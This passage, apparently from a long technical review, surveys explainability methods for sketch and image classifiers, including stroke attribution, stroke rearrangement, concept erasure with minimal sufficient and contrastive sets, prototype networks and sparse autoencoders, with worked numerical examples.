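where d is the distance from the pixel to the nearest line and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel on the line gets 0.88 and a pixel one unit away gets about 0.05. Moving a point now changes the ink around it smoothly, so the program can calculate how the model's score would respond.

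Unlike a bright patch on a saliency map, a stroke is something a tester can delete without touching the lines next to it. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues did this with ResNet-18. They used their values to find one short stroke whose removal would do the most harm, and deleted it. TU-Berlin in the table is a collection of 20,000 sketches in 250 classes:

| Accuracy | Complete sketches | Without one stroke of length 5 or less | Without one stroke of length 15 or less |
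|---|---|---|---|
| *Quick, Draw!* | 67.2% | 65.7% | 64.5% |
| TU-Berlin | 74.9% | 71.5% | 68.5% |

They present this as a weakness of sketch classifiers, since a person would hardly notice the missing stroke, but the losses are small. These figures suggest that few sketches have a short stroke whose removal alone changes the answer (a contrastive set with one member). The test leaves out longer strokes, such as the outline of a head, which are more likely to be necessary.

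Removing strokes can also help a search system find the photograph that matches a sketch. In another experiment, the program scored strokes by how well they made the sketch match the right photograph, then deleted those with low scores, so it used the right answer to decide what to delete. For shoes, the right photograph came first for 36.1% of the cleaned sketches, compared with 33.4% of the originals. For chairs, the figure rose from 53.3% to 54.9%.

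Seven people, all with some background in AI, took part in a test of whether the stroke values help people predict when a classifier is right. They saw four sketches with their values and had to pick the only one that the classifier had labelled correctly. They succeeded 75.9% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. When they had to pick the only wrongly labelled sketch, they succeeded 63.4% of the time. Both results are better than you might expect from the pixel study by Carter and colleagues, but these participants saw the whole sketch, so some of their success may come from noticing which sketches were badly drawn.

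Like saliency maps, the values only rank the strokes by influence, so they don't show which group of strokes would be enough on its own.

### Moving the strokes around

A list of important strokes also leaves out their arrangement. Two triangles on top of a circle can be a cat's ears, but the same triangles underneath it can't. Qu, Gryaditskaya and colleagues (2023), in *SketchXAI*, built a classifier that makes it possible to study arrangement separately. It doesn't receive a picture. For each stroke it receives the shape, the location of the first point, and the stroke's place in the order of drawing. Qu and colleagues then left out one kind of information at a time and measured the accuracy on the 345 classes of *Quick, Draw!*:

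| Information about the strokes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shape, location and order | 86.1% |
| No order | 83.7% |
| No location | 81.4% |
| No shape | 31.0% |

Shape matters by far the most. Arrangement may still matter despite the 81.4% accuracy without location, because a single stroke can draw several parts. In the example cat from Freitas and colleagues, one stroke contains the head and both ears, so its shape would still show how they are arranged. Using only where the strokes begin and the order in which people drew them gives 31.0% accuracy, compared with about 0.3% for guessing among 345 classes.

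To see what the complete classifier had learned, Qu and colleagues used it to rearrange drawings. In the first version of this test, a program scatters the strokes of a sketch over the page, then uses gradients to move them, step by step, in whichever direction makes the classifier more confident of the original class. If the classifier has learned what a sun looks like, the short lines should move back to positions around the circle, and in one example they did.

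The second version starts with an intact sketch, and the program moves its strokes to change the class the classifier assigns. The seat of a chair became the head of a broom, and the pieces of a bicycle formed something like a camera. Unlike a saliency map, which marks places in a fixed picture, these tests produce a new drawing each time, so a person can judge whether the arrangement that produces the classifier's answer makes sense.

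The classifier's output sometimes doesn't match how the drawing looks. When the program turned a sun into an apple, the result looked more like a pineapple, but the classifier still accepted it as an apple. In one sketch of a tree, the confidence jumped from 32.8% to 95.5% after the first step, although the drawing had barely changed.

Qu and colleagues took 1,000 sketches from each of 30 classes and tried to turn them into every other class. Almost anything could become bread, and they found that many sketches of bread in *Quick, Draw!* looked like other things, such as a shirt. After they replaced bread with another class, nearly everything could become a baseball bat, which also has many ambiguous sketches. The hardest class to imitate was the eye, whose sketches all look like eyes. A small set of strokes may therefore be enough for "bread" more because the training drawings are careless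 than because the strokes capture an identifying feature of bread.

The method does not reliably find a minimal set. Given three circles and the target "sun", the program should have pushed two off the page and kept one, but it removed only one and then got stuck with the other two pulling against each other.

Qu and colleagues also report results for an earlier method that replaced every stroke with one of seven basic shapes: a line, an arc, a square, a circle, a triangle, a U or an L. A classifier still recognised 91.8% of the resulting sketches when there were nine classes, which the earlier researchers had picked to suit the method. With 30 classes, accuracy fell to 62.4%. Very simple strokes are enough when the classes are few and easy to tell apart, which matches what Kisel and colleagues found for photographs.

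### From strokes to named parts

A stroke doesn't always correspond to one part of a drawing. One stroke may form a head with two ears, while a single ear may take three strokes. Finding out which parts a model needs, such as ears and whiskers, therefore requires drawings with labelled parts.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *SEA*, provide such labels in a collection called CommonSketch. It contains 23,100 sketches in 300 classes, and for each sketch it records which of the expected parts are present. They built it as follows:

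1. Twelve volunteers who had not studied art drew the objects in black on white, with 60 to 80 seconds for each sketch.
2. GPT-4o wrote a caption for every sketch. If the caption didn't contain the name of the object, the volunteers had to draw the sketch again.
3. GPT-4o then listed the parts and other visible features that people usually draw for each class. For a zebra, the list includes the head, ears, eyes, mouth, nostrils and stripes.
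4. People removed anything that a drawing can't show, such as the heart, and marked for every sketch which of the remaining items it contained.

The lists have 12.3 items on average for animals and 6.4 for sports equipment.

Park and colleagues also propose a score, SEA, for how efficiently a sketch conveys its subject. A sketch scores well if a model recognises it with few of the expected parts. The score combines two numbers. P is the probability that a model such as CLIP assigns to the right class, and v is the share of the expected parts that the sketch contains. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formulas are:

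reward = P^1.7 × ln(1/v) × tanh(4 × ln(P/v))

penalty = v^0.8 × (1 − P)^2.3 + 0.4 × (1 − P)^1.7

SEA = tanh(2.2 × (reward − penalty))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The reward grows with fewer parts, as long as P stays high. If P falls below v, the last factor turns negative, and so does the reward. This penalty grows as recognition gets worse, especially when the sketch has many parts.

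For example, one sketch of a hat has a quarter of the expected parts and P = 0.994. Its reward is about 1.37 and its penalty is almost zero, so its score is 0.995. Another sketch of a hat has more of the parts (v = 0.375) but P = 0.137. Its reward is about −0.03 and its penalty is 0.64, so its score is −0.90.

Both hats come from SEVA, the collection of sketches that people drew within 4 to 32 seconds. Park and colleagues give these values for four of its giraffes:

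| Time to draw | Expected parts present (v) | Probability of "giraffe" (P) | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.200 | 0.000 | −0.903 |
| 8 seconds | 0.267 | 0.926 | 0.988 |
| 16 seconds | 0.333 | 0.378 | −0.499 |
| 32 seconds | 0.533 | 0.994 | 0.874 |

The eight-second giraffe gets the highest score, because the model recognised it with about half as many parts as the 32-second one.

To compare the score with human judgement, Park and colleagues showed 27 people groups of three sketches ordered by score. The participants agreed with the order in about 88% of cases. This is encouraging, but it is easier for people to agree with a ranking they are shown than to produce the same ranking themselves.

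The score also depends on a model to tell which parts are present, and models often get this wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators on 85.5% of the listed parts. It missed about 17% of the parts that were present, and 6.5% of the parts it reported were absent. The best open model, Molmo, agreed with the annotators on 81.2%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL at 80.2%. The weakest, SmolVLM, scored 52.6%. The published figures imply that about 64% of the parts were present, so a program that always answered "present" would have beaten SmolVLM. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, since it had written the lists of parts and had already recognised every sketch in the collection.

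### A part can be present without being needed

CommonSketch shows which parts occur in recognisable sketches, but not which parts made them recognisable. Nearly every recognisable sketch of a giraffe might have legs, an eye and a long neck, but a model might need only the neck to recognise it. The scores of Feng and colleagues had the same weakness.

The way Park and colleagues built the collection makes this harder to determine. They replaced the sketches that GPT-4o didn't recognise, so nobody can check which parts those sketches lacked. They also adjusted the collection to balance how often each item occurs, so the frequencies don't show how often people would normally draw a part.

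The SEVA sketches do include failures, and the number of parts explains only some of the results. On average, sketches that took longer had more parts and were recognised better. But the model recognised the 16-second giraffe much less well than the eight-second one, even though the 16-second giraffe had more of the expected parts. One of the hats drawn in 32 seconds had P = 0.963, although it had the same share of parts as the hat with P = 0.137. Either the two hats had different parts, or one of them was better drawn. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it counts parts without identifying them.

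The labels in CommonSketch are a useful list of parts for a test that removes one part at a time. But they record only that a part is present, not where it is, and the files are plain images without separate strokes, so to remove a giraffe's neck, a tester would first have to find the lines that belong to it.

A classifier built to recognise sketches by their parts might avoid the problem. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed such a network in *Enhance Sketch Recognition's Explainability via Semantic Component-Level Parsing*. It compares each stroke with a stored description of every kind of part, such as a wing or a fuselage, then outputs a class for the sketch and the parts it found. In one comparison, training the network on sketches with a part label for every stroke raised its accuracy from about 91% to more than 95%.

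Such a network can support the answer "airplane" by identifying a fuselage and wings. This is closer to an explanation than a list made by someone else, because the network uses the comparison with parts to choose the class. But the standard design mixes the information about parts with the original information about the strokes before the final step. The network could therefore recognise an airplane partly from some other property of the lines and also report the wings. Deleting the wings would still be the way to check how much the answer depends on them.

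### Which parts do people rely on?

The difference between naming a part and needing it also matters in studies of people. In the conference abstract *Identifying features for superordinate object classification through creative drawings*, Schmidt, A-Izzeddin and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to invent new members of nine broad classes, such as animal, plant, building and tool. Viewers can't recognise a drawing of an invented animal as a cat or a flamingo, so they have to go by whatever makes something look like an animal in general.

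Another 16 people sorted the drawings into the nine classes or suggested a new class. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 89% for drawings of familiar things and about 10% for guessing. They did particularly well with animals, plants, buildings and vehicles. A third group of 35 people marked and named the parts that they thought defined each drawing. Common answers for animals were "leg" and "eye". People tended to sort the drawings more accurately when the third group agreed on the part names, and when a class shared few part names with other classes.

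This suggests that a few typical parts can be enough to identify an object's broad class, even when the whole object is new. But the evidence is only what people believe they used. Someone might recognise an invented animal by its posture and then point to the legs because they are easy to name.

In *Superordinate Categorization Based on the Perceptual Organization of Parts*, Tiedemann, Schmidt and Fleming (2022) made 110 sequences in which a shape gradually turns from animal-like to plant-like. They did this by varying the parts that sprout from the shape, how curved the parts are, and whether pairs of parts are symmetrical. All three properties correlated strongly with whether people judged the shape to be an animal or a plant.

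Since the researchers controlled these properties, this is better evidence of cause than a list of names. It also shows that the names may be too coarse, because the same limb can look like a leg or a branch depending on how it curves and whether it has a match on the other side.

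## Can the smallest sufficient set of concepts be computed?

Deleting parts of a cat from a drawing can show which ones a model needs, but a cat with a dozen parts gives 4,096 combinations. Some researchers instead erase concepts from the model's activations, which a program can do thousands of times without changing the drawing. For a fixed list of concepts, the program can find minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if any concept is removed, and sometimes the smallest one. How informative these sets are depends on which concepts are on the list and how well the erasing works.

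### Why sensitivity is not enough

Many of these methods represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations, called a concept vector. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a well-known method from 2018, finds this direction from examples. A researcher collects pictures that show whiskers and random pictures, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the pictures with whiskers. TCAV then takes many cat pictures and checks, for each one, whether moving its activations slightly in this direction would raise the score for "cat". The TCAV score for whiskers is the share of cat pictures whose "cat" score would rise.

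Canizales and colleagues object that this kind of sensitivity doesn't show whether a concept is necessary or sufficient. An imaginary model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose "cat" beats the next-best label by a margin of

margin = −3.7 + 3 × ears + 1 × whiskers + 1 × stripes + 0.5 × orange

where each attribute counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The model answers "cat" whenever the margin is above zero. A drawing with all four attributes has a margin of 1.8.

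Increasing any attribute raises the margin, so all four get a perfect TCAV score. But the ears alone give a margin of −0.7, so they aren't sufficient. The margin is still 0.8 without the whiskers, so they aren't necessary. The orange fill also gets a perfect score, although adding it never changes the answer, whichever other attributes are present.

### Minimal sets for one cat

Research on formal explanations has exact definitions for the two kinds of set that matter here. Let v be the input, M(v) = k the model's answer, and vⱼ the value of feature j. A set X of features is sufficient if

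for every possible input x: if xⱼ = vⱼ for all j in X, then M(x) = k

A minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation. A set X is enough to change the answer if

there is an input x with xⱼ = vⱼ for all j outside X, and M(x) ≠ k

A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of this second kind, or a contrastive set.

To apply these definitions to concepts, Canizales and colleagues erase concepts from the embedding z before the model's head turns it into a label. A list b has one entry per concept, with 1 for "keep" and 0 for "erase". A set X of concepts is then sufficient if

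head(erase(z, b)) = k for every b with bⱼ = 1 for all j in X

A set of concepts X is enough to change the answer if erasing some or all of its concepts, while keeping every concept outside X, can lead to a different label. In the original definition, a pixel can take many values, but here a concept is either kept or erased.

For the imaginary cat, a few combinations are enough to find all the sets:

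| Concepts kept | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ears, whiskers, stripes, orange | 1.8 | Cat |
| Ears, whiskers | 0.3 | Cat |
| Ears, stripes | 0.3 | Cat |
| Ears, orange | −0.2 | Not cat |
| Ears | −0.7 | Not cat |
| Whiskers, stripes, orange | −1.2 | Not cat |

The minimal sufficient sets are {ears, whiskers} and {ears, stripes}. Erasing the ears changes the answer, as does erasing both the whiskers and the stripes, so the contrastive sets are {ears} and {whiskers, stripes}. None of these four sets includes orange.

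Every sufficient set must share at least one member with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set contained neither whiskers nor stripes, erasing those two would leave it intact, so the model would have to keep its answer. But {whiskers, stripes} is a contrastive set, so erasing it changes the answer. A set that shares a member with each of several others is a hitting set of them. The minimal hitting sets of {ears} and {whiskers, stripes} are {ears, whiskers} and {ears, stripes}, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Likewise, the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets are the minimal contrastive sets, so a program given all the minimal sets of one kind can compute the other kind without running the model again.

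### Erasing a concept

Canizales and colleagues tested this approach on ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP, using photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes and satellite images of ten kinds of land. They made each concept vector by averaging CLIP's embeddings of captions for a word, so they didn't need example pictures. The captions include "a sketch of a", "a doodle of a" and "a cartoon", as well as many kinds of photo. For ResNet18 and VGG19, the program maps the classifier's embedding into CLIP's space, erases concepts there, and maps the result back to the classifier's head.

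They compared three ways of erasing. Their own method, Ortho, makes the smallest change to the embedding that brings the chosen concepts to zero and leaves the strengths of the others as they were:

r = z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The new embedding is r, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and t lists the strengths the concepts should have afterwards. G is CᵀC, and G⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which exists even when some of the concept vectors are redundant.

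Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, z = (2, 1), the vector for ears is (1, 0) and the vector for whiskers is (0.6, 0.8). Both concepts have a strength of 2. Setting the first number to zero would erase the ears, but it would also reduce the whiskers to 0.8, because the two vectors overlap. Ortho produces (0, 2.5), which erases the ears and keeps the whiskers at 2. This raises the second number from 1 to 2.5, so the new embedding may be unlike any that a real picture would produce.

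To erase concepts, SpLiCE rewrites the embedding as a mixture of a few concept vectors, removes the chosen ones and adds up the rest. Anything the mixture can't express is lost, so the model's answer can change before any concept is erased. This happened so often with VGG19 that Canizales and colleagues did not use SpLiCE for that model.

LEACE learns from pictures with and without the concept. It changes the embeddings as little as possible while guaranteeing that no linear classifier can detect the concept any more. However, it must be recalculated for every new combination of concepts, and it produced hardly any sufficient sets within the limits of the search.

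### Searching hundreds of concepts

Checking the definition directly is impossible for a vocabulary of realistic size. With 300 concepts, a program would have to try 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the others to confirm that a set of ten is sufficient. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that putting an erased concept back never moves the model away from its original answer. If this is true, the program only has to erase all the concepts outside the set together and run the head once.

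The imaginary cat satisfies the assumption because all four weights are positive. If the cat also wears a bone-shaped tag that lowers the margin by 1, the model still outputs "cat", with a margin of 0.8. The single test erases the tag along with the stripes and the orange, which leaves a margin of 0.3, so {ears, whiskers} passes. But if the tag stays, the margin is −0.7, so the set isn't sufficient by the full definition, which requires the ears, whiskers and stripes.

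One of the search programs, XpEnum, uses hitting sets. For the original cat without a tag, it could proceed like this:

1. It has found no contrastive sets yet, so it starts with the empty set. Erasing all four concepts changes the answer. It then takes concepts out of the erased set one at a time, as long as the answer stays changed, and ends up with the contrastive set {whiskers, stripes}.
2. It picks a hitting set of what it has found, such as {whiskers}. Keeping only the whiskers isn't enough for "cat", so it shrinks the set of erased concepts again and finds {ears}.
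3. The next hitting set is {ears, whiskers}. The answer is "cat", and neither concept can go, so this is a minimal sufficient set.
4. The only other minimal hitting set is {ears, stripes}, which also passes.
5. Every remaining hitting set contains one of these two, so the search is complete.

A smallest sufficient set can, in principle, be computed. Any sufficient set has to hit all the contrastive sets found so far, so if the program always chooses a hitting set with as few members as possible, the first one that passes is also a smallest sufficient set. For the cat, this takes 15 runs of the head, one fewer than trying all 16 combinations, but 150 concepts have about 10⁴⁵ combinations.

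In practice the searches stopped early. XpEnum had 250 rounds per picture. A simpler program, NaiveEnum, tried every set of one or two concepts. A third, XpSatEnum, took the sets that XpEnum had found for any picture in a group and tested them on the other pictures in that group. The table shows the average number of sets per picture with Ortho:

| Pictures | Kind of set | NaiveEnum | XpEnum | XpSatEnum |
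|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled correctly | Sufficient | 216.2 | 42.5 | 547.7 |
| | Contrastive | 3.5 | 8.0 | 1,601.7 |
| Cats labelled correctly | Sufficient | 167.0 | 62.6 | 713.6 |
| | Contrastive | 48.1 | 7.1 | 336.8 |
| Lakes labelled "pasture" | Sufficient | 3.8 | 194.9 | 10,233.8 |
| | Contrastive | 464.7 | 51.6 | 665.0 |

These counts include only the sets each search found before it stopped. They still show that a small sufficient set is often easy to find. Correctly labelled cars had, on average, over 200 sufficient sets of one or two concepts, so the smallest set usually had no more than two concepts. If a program reports just one of these sets, its selection is arbitrary.

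### Milk, ghosts and missing ears

The results are more consistent across a group of pictures than for a single picture. When Canizales and colleagues randomly split each group in half, the same sets were usually the most frequent in both halves. In most groups, ten or fewer sets were enough to cover every picture. Sets with one or two concepts tended to apply to more pictures than larger sets did.

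The sets recur in both halves, so they aren't due to quirks of individual photographs. The concepts may still not mean what their names suggest, because a systematic flaw in the mapping or the erasure would also recur in both halves.

Some of the frequent sets look sensible. "Taxi" alone was sufficient for 86% of the correctly labelled cars in ResNet18, and "reptile" alone for 94% of the frogs in CLIP (frogs are amphibians, but the connection is clear). Others are harder to explain. A concept has a negative strength when the embedding points away from it, and keeping only a negative "flight" was sufficient for 88% of the cars. That might help to rule out planes and birds, but it doesn't distinguish a car from a ship.

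For the cat pictures that VGG19 labelled correctly, the most common sufficient set was {milk}, which applied to 57% of them. Steak and smoke together covered 11%, although some pictures may be counted more than once. Ears and whiskers were not among the most common sets. Canizales and colleagues had removed words too close to the class names, so a word that often appears alongside "cat" in captions may have replaced a word for the cat itself. On satellite images of farmland, "memorial", "jacket" and "ghost" were each sufficient alone for more than 85% of the pictures with the same kind of network.

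To measure how common such results are, Canizales and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro sort the vocabulary into relevant and irrelevant words for each group. Sensible sets outnumbered completely implausible ones, but many sets mixed relevant and irrelevant words, such as boat, sausage, wreck and sea for ships. VGG19 did worst, which they suspect may come more from the mapping between VGG19 and CLIP than from how VGG19 classifies.

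They also read some combinations as evidence that the model separates the meanings of a word. One set for ships contains a positive "bay" and a negative "velvet", and they suggest that "velvet" rules out "bay" as the colour of a horse. The interpretation is ingenious, but "ghost" is sufficient for farmland, so it is hard to know when to trust an interpretation because it fits the words.

Canizales and colleagues tested the concepts more directly by editing the pictures. They took contrastive sets such as {sea, freight} for a ship and used an image-editing model to remove those things from the photograph. Erasing the concepts from the activations had changed the classifiers' answers, so removing the objects should have changed them too. But the classifiers still gave the original answer for 96% of the edited pictures, because the removed concepts were still present in the embeddings. The encoder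 had apparently inferred the sea from the ship.

A contrastive set of concepts can't be turned into instructions for editing a drawing. Even if erasing the concept of whiskers changes the model's answer, the model may still recognise a drawing without whiskers, because the ears and face are enough for the encoder to represent them anyway. Only changing the drawing itself can show which features it needs.

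### What the guarantee leaves out

A formal explanation's mathematical guarantee applies only to the erased embeddings, and only if the method's assumptions hold. One assumption is that the heads are monotonic. To test this, Canizales and colleagues took sufficient sets that had passed the single test and put back up to ten random concepts, one after another. For correctly labelled cats, the answer stayed the same in 75% of these checks. The figure for other groups ranged from 53%, for rivers labelled as farmland, to 99%. The researchers regard this as probabilistic support for the assumption, but failing a quarter of the checks is a lot for a method that offers a guarantee.

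The quick test is more reliable for contrastive sets. Canizales and colleagues prove that it gives the right minimal contrastive sets even if the head isn't monotonic, provided that no smaller set also passes. However, XpEnum shrinks a set by dropping one concept at a time. Without monotonicity it could stop too early, because it might only be able to reach a smaller set by dropping two concepts together.

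The erasure is also incomplete, because Ortho only changes the embedding along the directions in its vocabulary. CLIP's embedding space has 512 dimensions, so a vocabulary of 300 concepts leaves at least 212 independent directions unchanged. When {taxi} keeps the answer "car", the head still receives everything in those directions. The sufficient set is therefore the taxi concept plus whatever the vocabulary can't describe.

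To check whether a vocabulary was rich enough, Canizales and colleagues erased all its concepts at once. If the model's answer stays the same, it must be using something outside the vocabulary. For CLIP, erasing 150 well-chosen words was enough to change the answer for at least 75% of the photographs with any of the three methods. Choosing the words by how often they occur in captions would have required 650. The main experiments left out pictures for which the answer never changed, so their results apply only to pictures that the vocabulary can explain.

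The mapping to CLIP and back adds errors of its own. In one test on VGG19, an independent measure of the concept "wings" was 0.003 in the original embeddings, 0.335 after the mapping and 0.187 after the program had erased "wings". Erasing the concept reduced the measure, but it remained higher than in the original embeddings. The mapping for ResNet18 was better, and the same measure fell from 0.184 to −0.273.

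Finally, a vocabulary can contain several words for nearly the same thing. Canizales and colleagues removed near-duplicates but kept "taxi", "van", "wagon" and "civic", which all refer to vehicles. If each can replace the others, there are many more minimal sets, but the extra ones reveal nothing new about the model.

### Minimal but not small

*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) avoids the vocabulary by using the units of the network's last hidden layer. The paper calls what each unit captures a concept, but the units have no names, so they are internal features. The classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds. It has 512 of these units, with activations between 0 and 1, and a linear layer that adds up the activations with different weights for each class.

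Because the last layer is linear, a program can calculate the worst case exactly and doesn't need to assume monotonicity. For each rival class, it computes

Γ(S) = δ + (sum of xΔ over the units in S) + (sum of min(0, Δ) over all other units)

S is the set of units with fixed activations, x is a unit's activation, Δ is how strongly the unit favours the predicted class over the rival, and δ is a constant. The last sum assumes that every free unit takes the value least favourable to the predicted class. If Γ(S) is positive for every rival, S is sufficient.

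The cat with the tag shows how demanding this is. In the version of the drawing without a tag, {ears, whiskers} leaves open whether a tag is present, so the worst case includes one and the score is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. The program has to add either the stripes, as further evidence for "cat", or "no tag", to rule the tag out. In a network with hundreds of units, many may be in the set only to rule something out.

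To find a minimal set, the program starts with all the units and removes them one at a time, as long as Γ stays positive for every rival. The result depends on the order. In the imaginary model from the beginning, "cat" required whiskers, plus either ears or both stripes and orange. Removing the ears first leads to a minimal set of three, while removing the stripes first leads to a minimal set of two.

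With only two classes, finding the smallest set is easy. You rank the units by how much they contribute to the margin and add them, largest first, until the margin is safe. With more classes, a unit can help against dogs and do nothing against birds, so no single ranking works. Hoarau and colleagues write the search for the smallest set as an integer programming problem, which a solver can answer exactly for small networks but not in reasonable time for large ones. They therefore compared three quick rules:

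| Rule for removing units | Average size of the set (of 512) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the worst margin as large as possible | 353.8 | 331 ms |
| Remove the smallest total contribution first | 372.0 | 6.2 ms |
| Go through the units in their original order | 434.4 | 5.0 ms |

Even the best rule kept about 69% of the units. Nobody could read a minimal set of 354 units as an explanation, so Hoarau and colleagues project it back onto the photograph as a heat map. The map shows where the units' evidence comes from, but a viewer again has to guess which attributes matter there.

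The sets are so large partly because the test is strict. Hoarau and colleagues require the answer to hold for every combination of values in the free units, including combinations no photograph could produce. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient sets took up only 4% of a photograph, but their program tested them against a single masked picture.

Duplicate units make this worse, and Hoarau and colleagues found that several units often respond to the same thing. Suppose the imaginary model represents the ears with three units of weight 1 instead of one unit of weight 3. Its answer stays the same for every drawing. But the five units for ears, whiskers and stripes now all have the same weight, and any four of them form a minimal sufficient set, so there are five sets of four units instead of two sets of two. Erasing a single ear unit no longer changes the answer, so the ears no longer look necessary.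 In reality the three ear units would switch on and off together, but the calculation treats them as independent. Sparse autoencoders, which are designed to find more separate features inside a network, might help.

### Explanations made of examples

Another family of networks compares parts of a picture with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. The best-known one, ProtoPNet, explains an answer by showing the prototypes that matched most strongly. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these prototypes are enough to guarantee the answer.

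They illustrate the problem with two kinds of penguin and five prototypes. (The names are only for the reader, since the network works with unnamed patches.)

| Prototype | Match with the picture | Weight for emperor penguin | Weight for royal penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
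| Royal yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 points for the emperor penguin and 115 for the royal penguin. ProtoPNet might explain the answer with the strongest match, the royal beak. But another picture could have the same royal beak and also match the two emperor prototypes at strengths of 6 and 7. The emperor penguin would then get 137 points and the royal penguin 115, although the royal beak would still be the strongest match.

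An abductive latent explanation lists as many prototypes as are needed to guarantee the model's prediction. In the simplest version, a program adds them from the strongest match down, so no unlisted prototype can match more strongly than the last one listed. Here the second prototype is the emperor neck patch, with a match of 3. In the worst case, the remaining evidence for the emperor penguin is also 3 and the royal crest is missing. The royal penguin still wins by 95 to 81, so two prototypes are sufficient. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong penguin, but it has to be included because it shows how weak that evidence is.

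With this version, real networks needed far more than two prototypes, averaging 25 for photographs of cars, 78 for pets and 239 for birds. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the usual explanations with about ten prototypes are misleading because they don't guarantee the network's answer. Other versions use the distances between prototypes to calculate tighter limits, but on the detailed photographs they often needed thousands of patch-prototype pairs.

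Wrong answers needed larger sets than correct ones, averaging 62 prototypes compared with 37 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. This agrees with what Kelly, Chanchal and Blake found for pixels and disagrees with Carter and colleagues, though sets of prototypes may behave differently from sets of pixels.

### Models that decide on few features

If ordinary networks spread their decisions over hundreds of features, one solution is to train networks that don't. PIP-Net is a prototype network whose training pushes most of the weights in its last layer to zero, and the rest can't be negative. Only a few prototypes can then add to the score of any class. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, compared it with ProtoPNet and several others. The table gives the smallest average number of prototypes that any of their methods needed to guarantee an answer:

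| | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, prototypes needed | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| PIP-Net, prototypes needed | 103 | 30 | 18 |
| ProtoPNet, accuracy | 82.8% | 89.3% | 83.9% |
| PIP-Net, accuracy | 80.5% | 88.7% | 82.7% |

PIP-Net lost at most 2.3 percentage points of accuracy while using much smaller sets. But the size of the sets varied a lot between pictures. For birds, the standard deviation was 38, more than twice the average. Canizales and colleagues cite a study in which most participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts and were most accurate with at most eight. Even PIP-Net's 18 prototypes are slightly more than most participants preferred, and a person would still have to work out whether each patch matters for its colour, texture or shape.

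A network can also be trained to check one property at a time and stop when the results settle the class, an approach called information pursuit. For a cat, it might check for pointed ears, then stripes, then whiskers. The results are sufficient by design, because any drawing with the same results would go through the same checks and get the same label. They aren't necessarily minimal, since the check for stripes may have been unnecessary. They also explain only the network that produced them, so training this more interpretable model doesn't show what GPT-4o or CLIP needs.

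Most of the evidence here on sets of concepts, units and prototypes comes from photographs and satellite images. Handwritten digits are the closest thing to drawings. Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with up to 100 prototypes on MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and found that an average of 8.8 prototypes were enough to guarantee an answer. MNIST was the only one of their seven collections with an average below ten. Black strokes on a plain background may leave a model with less to rule out, but MNIST also has just ten classes, all easy to tell apart. The number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 also has ten and needed 41 prototypes.

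## Do single internal features stand for the parts of a drawing?

The internal features in Hoarau and colleagues' sets had no names, and several of them often responded to the same thing. Finding out what a model needs would be much easier if it had exactly one internal feature for ears and another for whiskers, because a tester could switch off the ear feature and see whether the model still answers "cat". Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, and some of those they find seem to match parts of a drawing. But the model may not need a feature that is active on the ears, and a second autoencoder trained on the same model may not find that feature.

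### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more properties than it has units, so it stores them as overlapping directions. Suppose a layer describes each patch of a picture with only two numbers, but uses three directions: (1, 0) for ears, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for leaves. A patch with an ear might produce the activations (3, 0), and a patch with a wheel (−1.5, 2.6). The first number changes for ears, wheels and leaves, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. But if patches rarely show more than one of the three, a program can still tell which one is there from the direction of the activations.

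A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such directions from a model's activations. The studies below use several versions of it. One common version computes

z = TopK(W₁(x − b))

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of activations and b is an offset. The first line gives every direction a coefficient and keeps only the k largest, so nearly all the numbers in z are zero. The second line multiplies each direction, stored as a column of W₂, by its coefficient and adds the results. Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and b to make x̂ as close as possible to x. For the patch with the ear, a well-trained autoencoder would produce the coefficients 3, 0 and 0, which reproduce (3, 0) exactly.

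Each direction, together with its coefficient, is one internal feature. Real autoencoders have thousands of these features. The concept vectors of Canizales and colleagues start from a word, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features without words or labels. A person names each feature afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The name is only a guess about what the feature responds to. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats such features as hypotheses that researchers should test with controlled interventions. The usual intervention is steering, which changes a feature's coefficient while the model is running:

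new activations = old activations + (v − z) × d

In this formula, z is the feature's current coefficient, d is its direction, and v is the coefficient the researcher wants. A v larger than z strengthens the feature. Setting v to 0 removes it, which researchers call ablation. A negative v pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The rest of the model then runs as usual, and the researcher checks whether the output has changed.

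### Eyes made of text

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) include a short study of drawings made of text. The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write smiley faces as ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and as SVG files, which list shapes with their positions, sizes and colours in code. They removed every comment that might identify the face or its parts, then looked at the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5.

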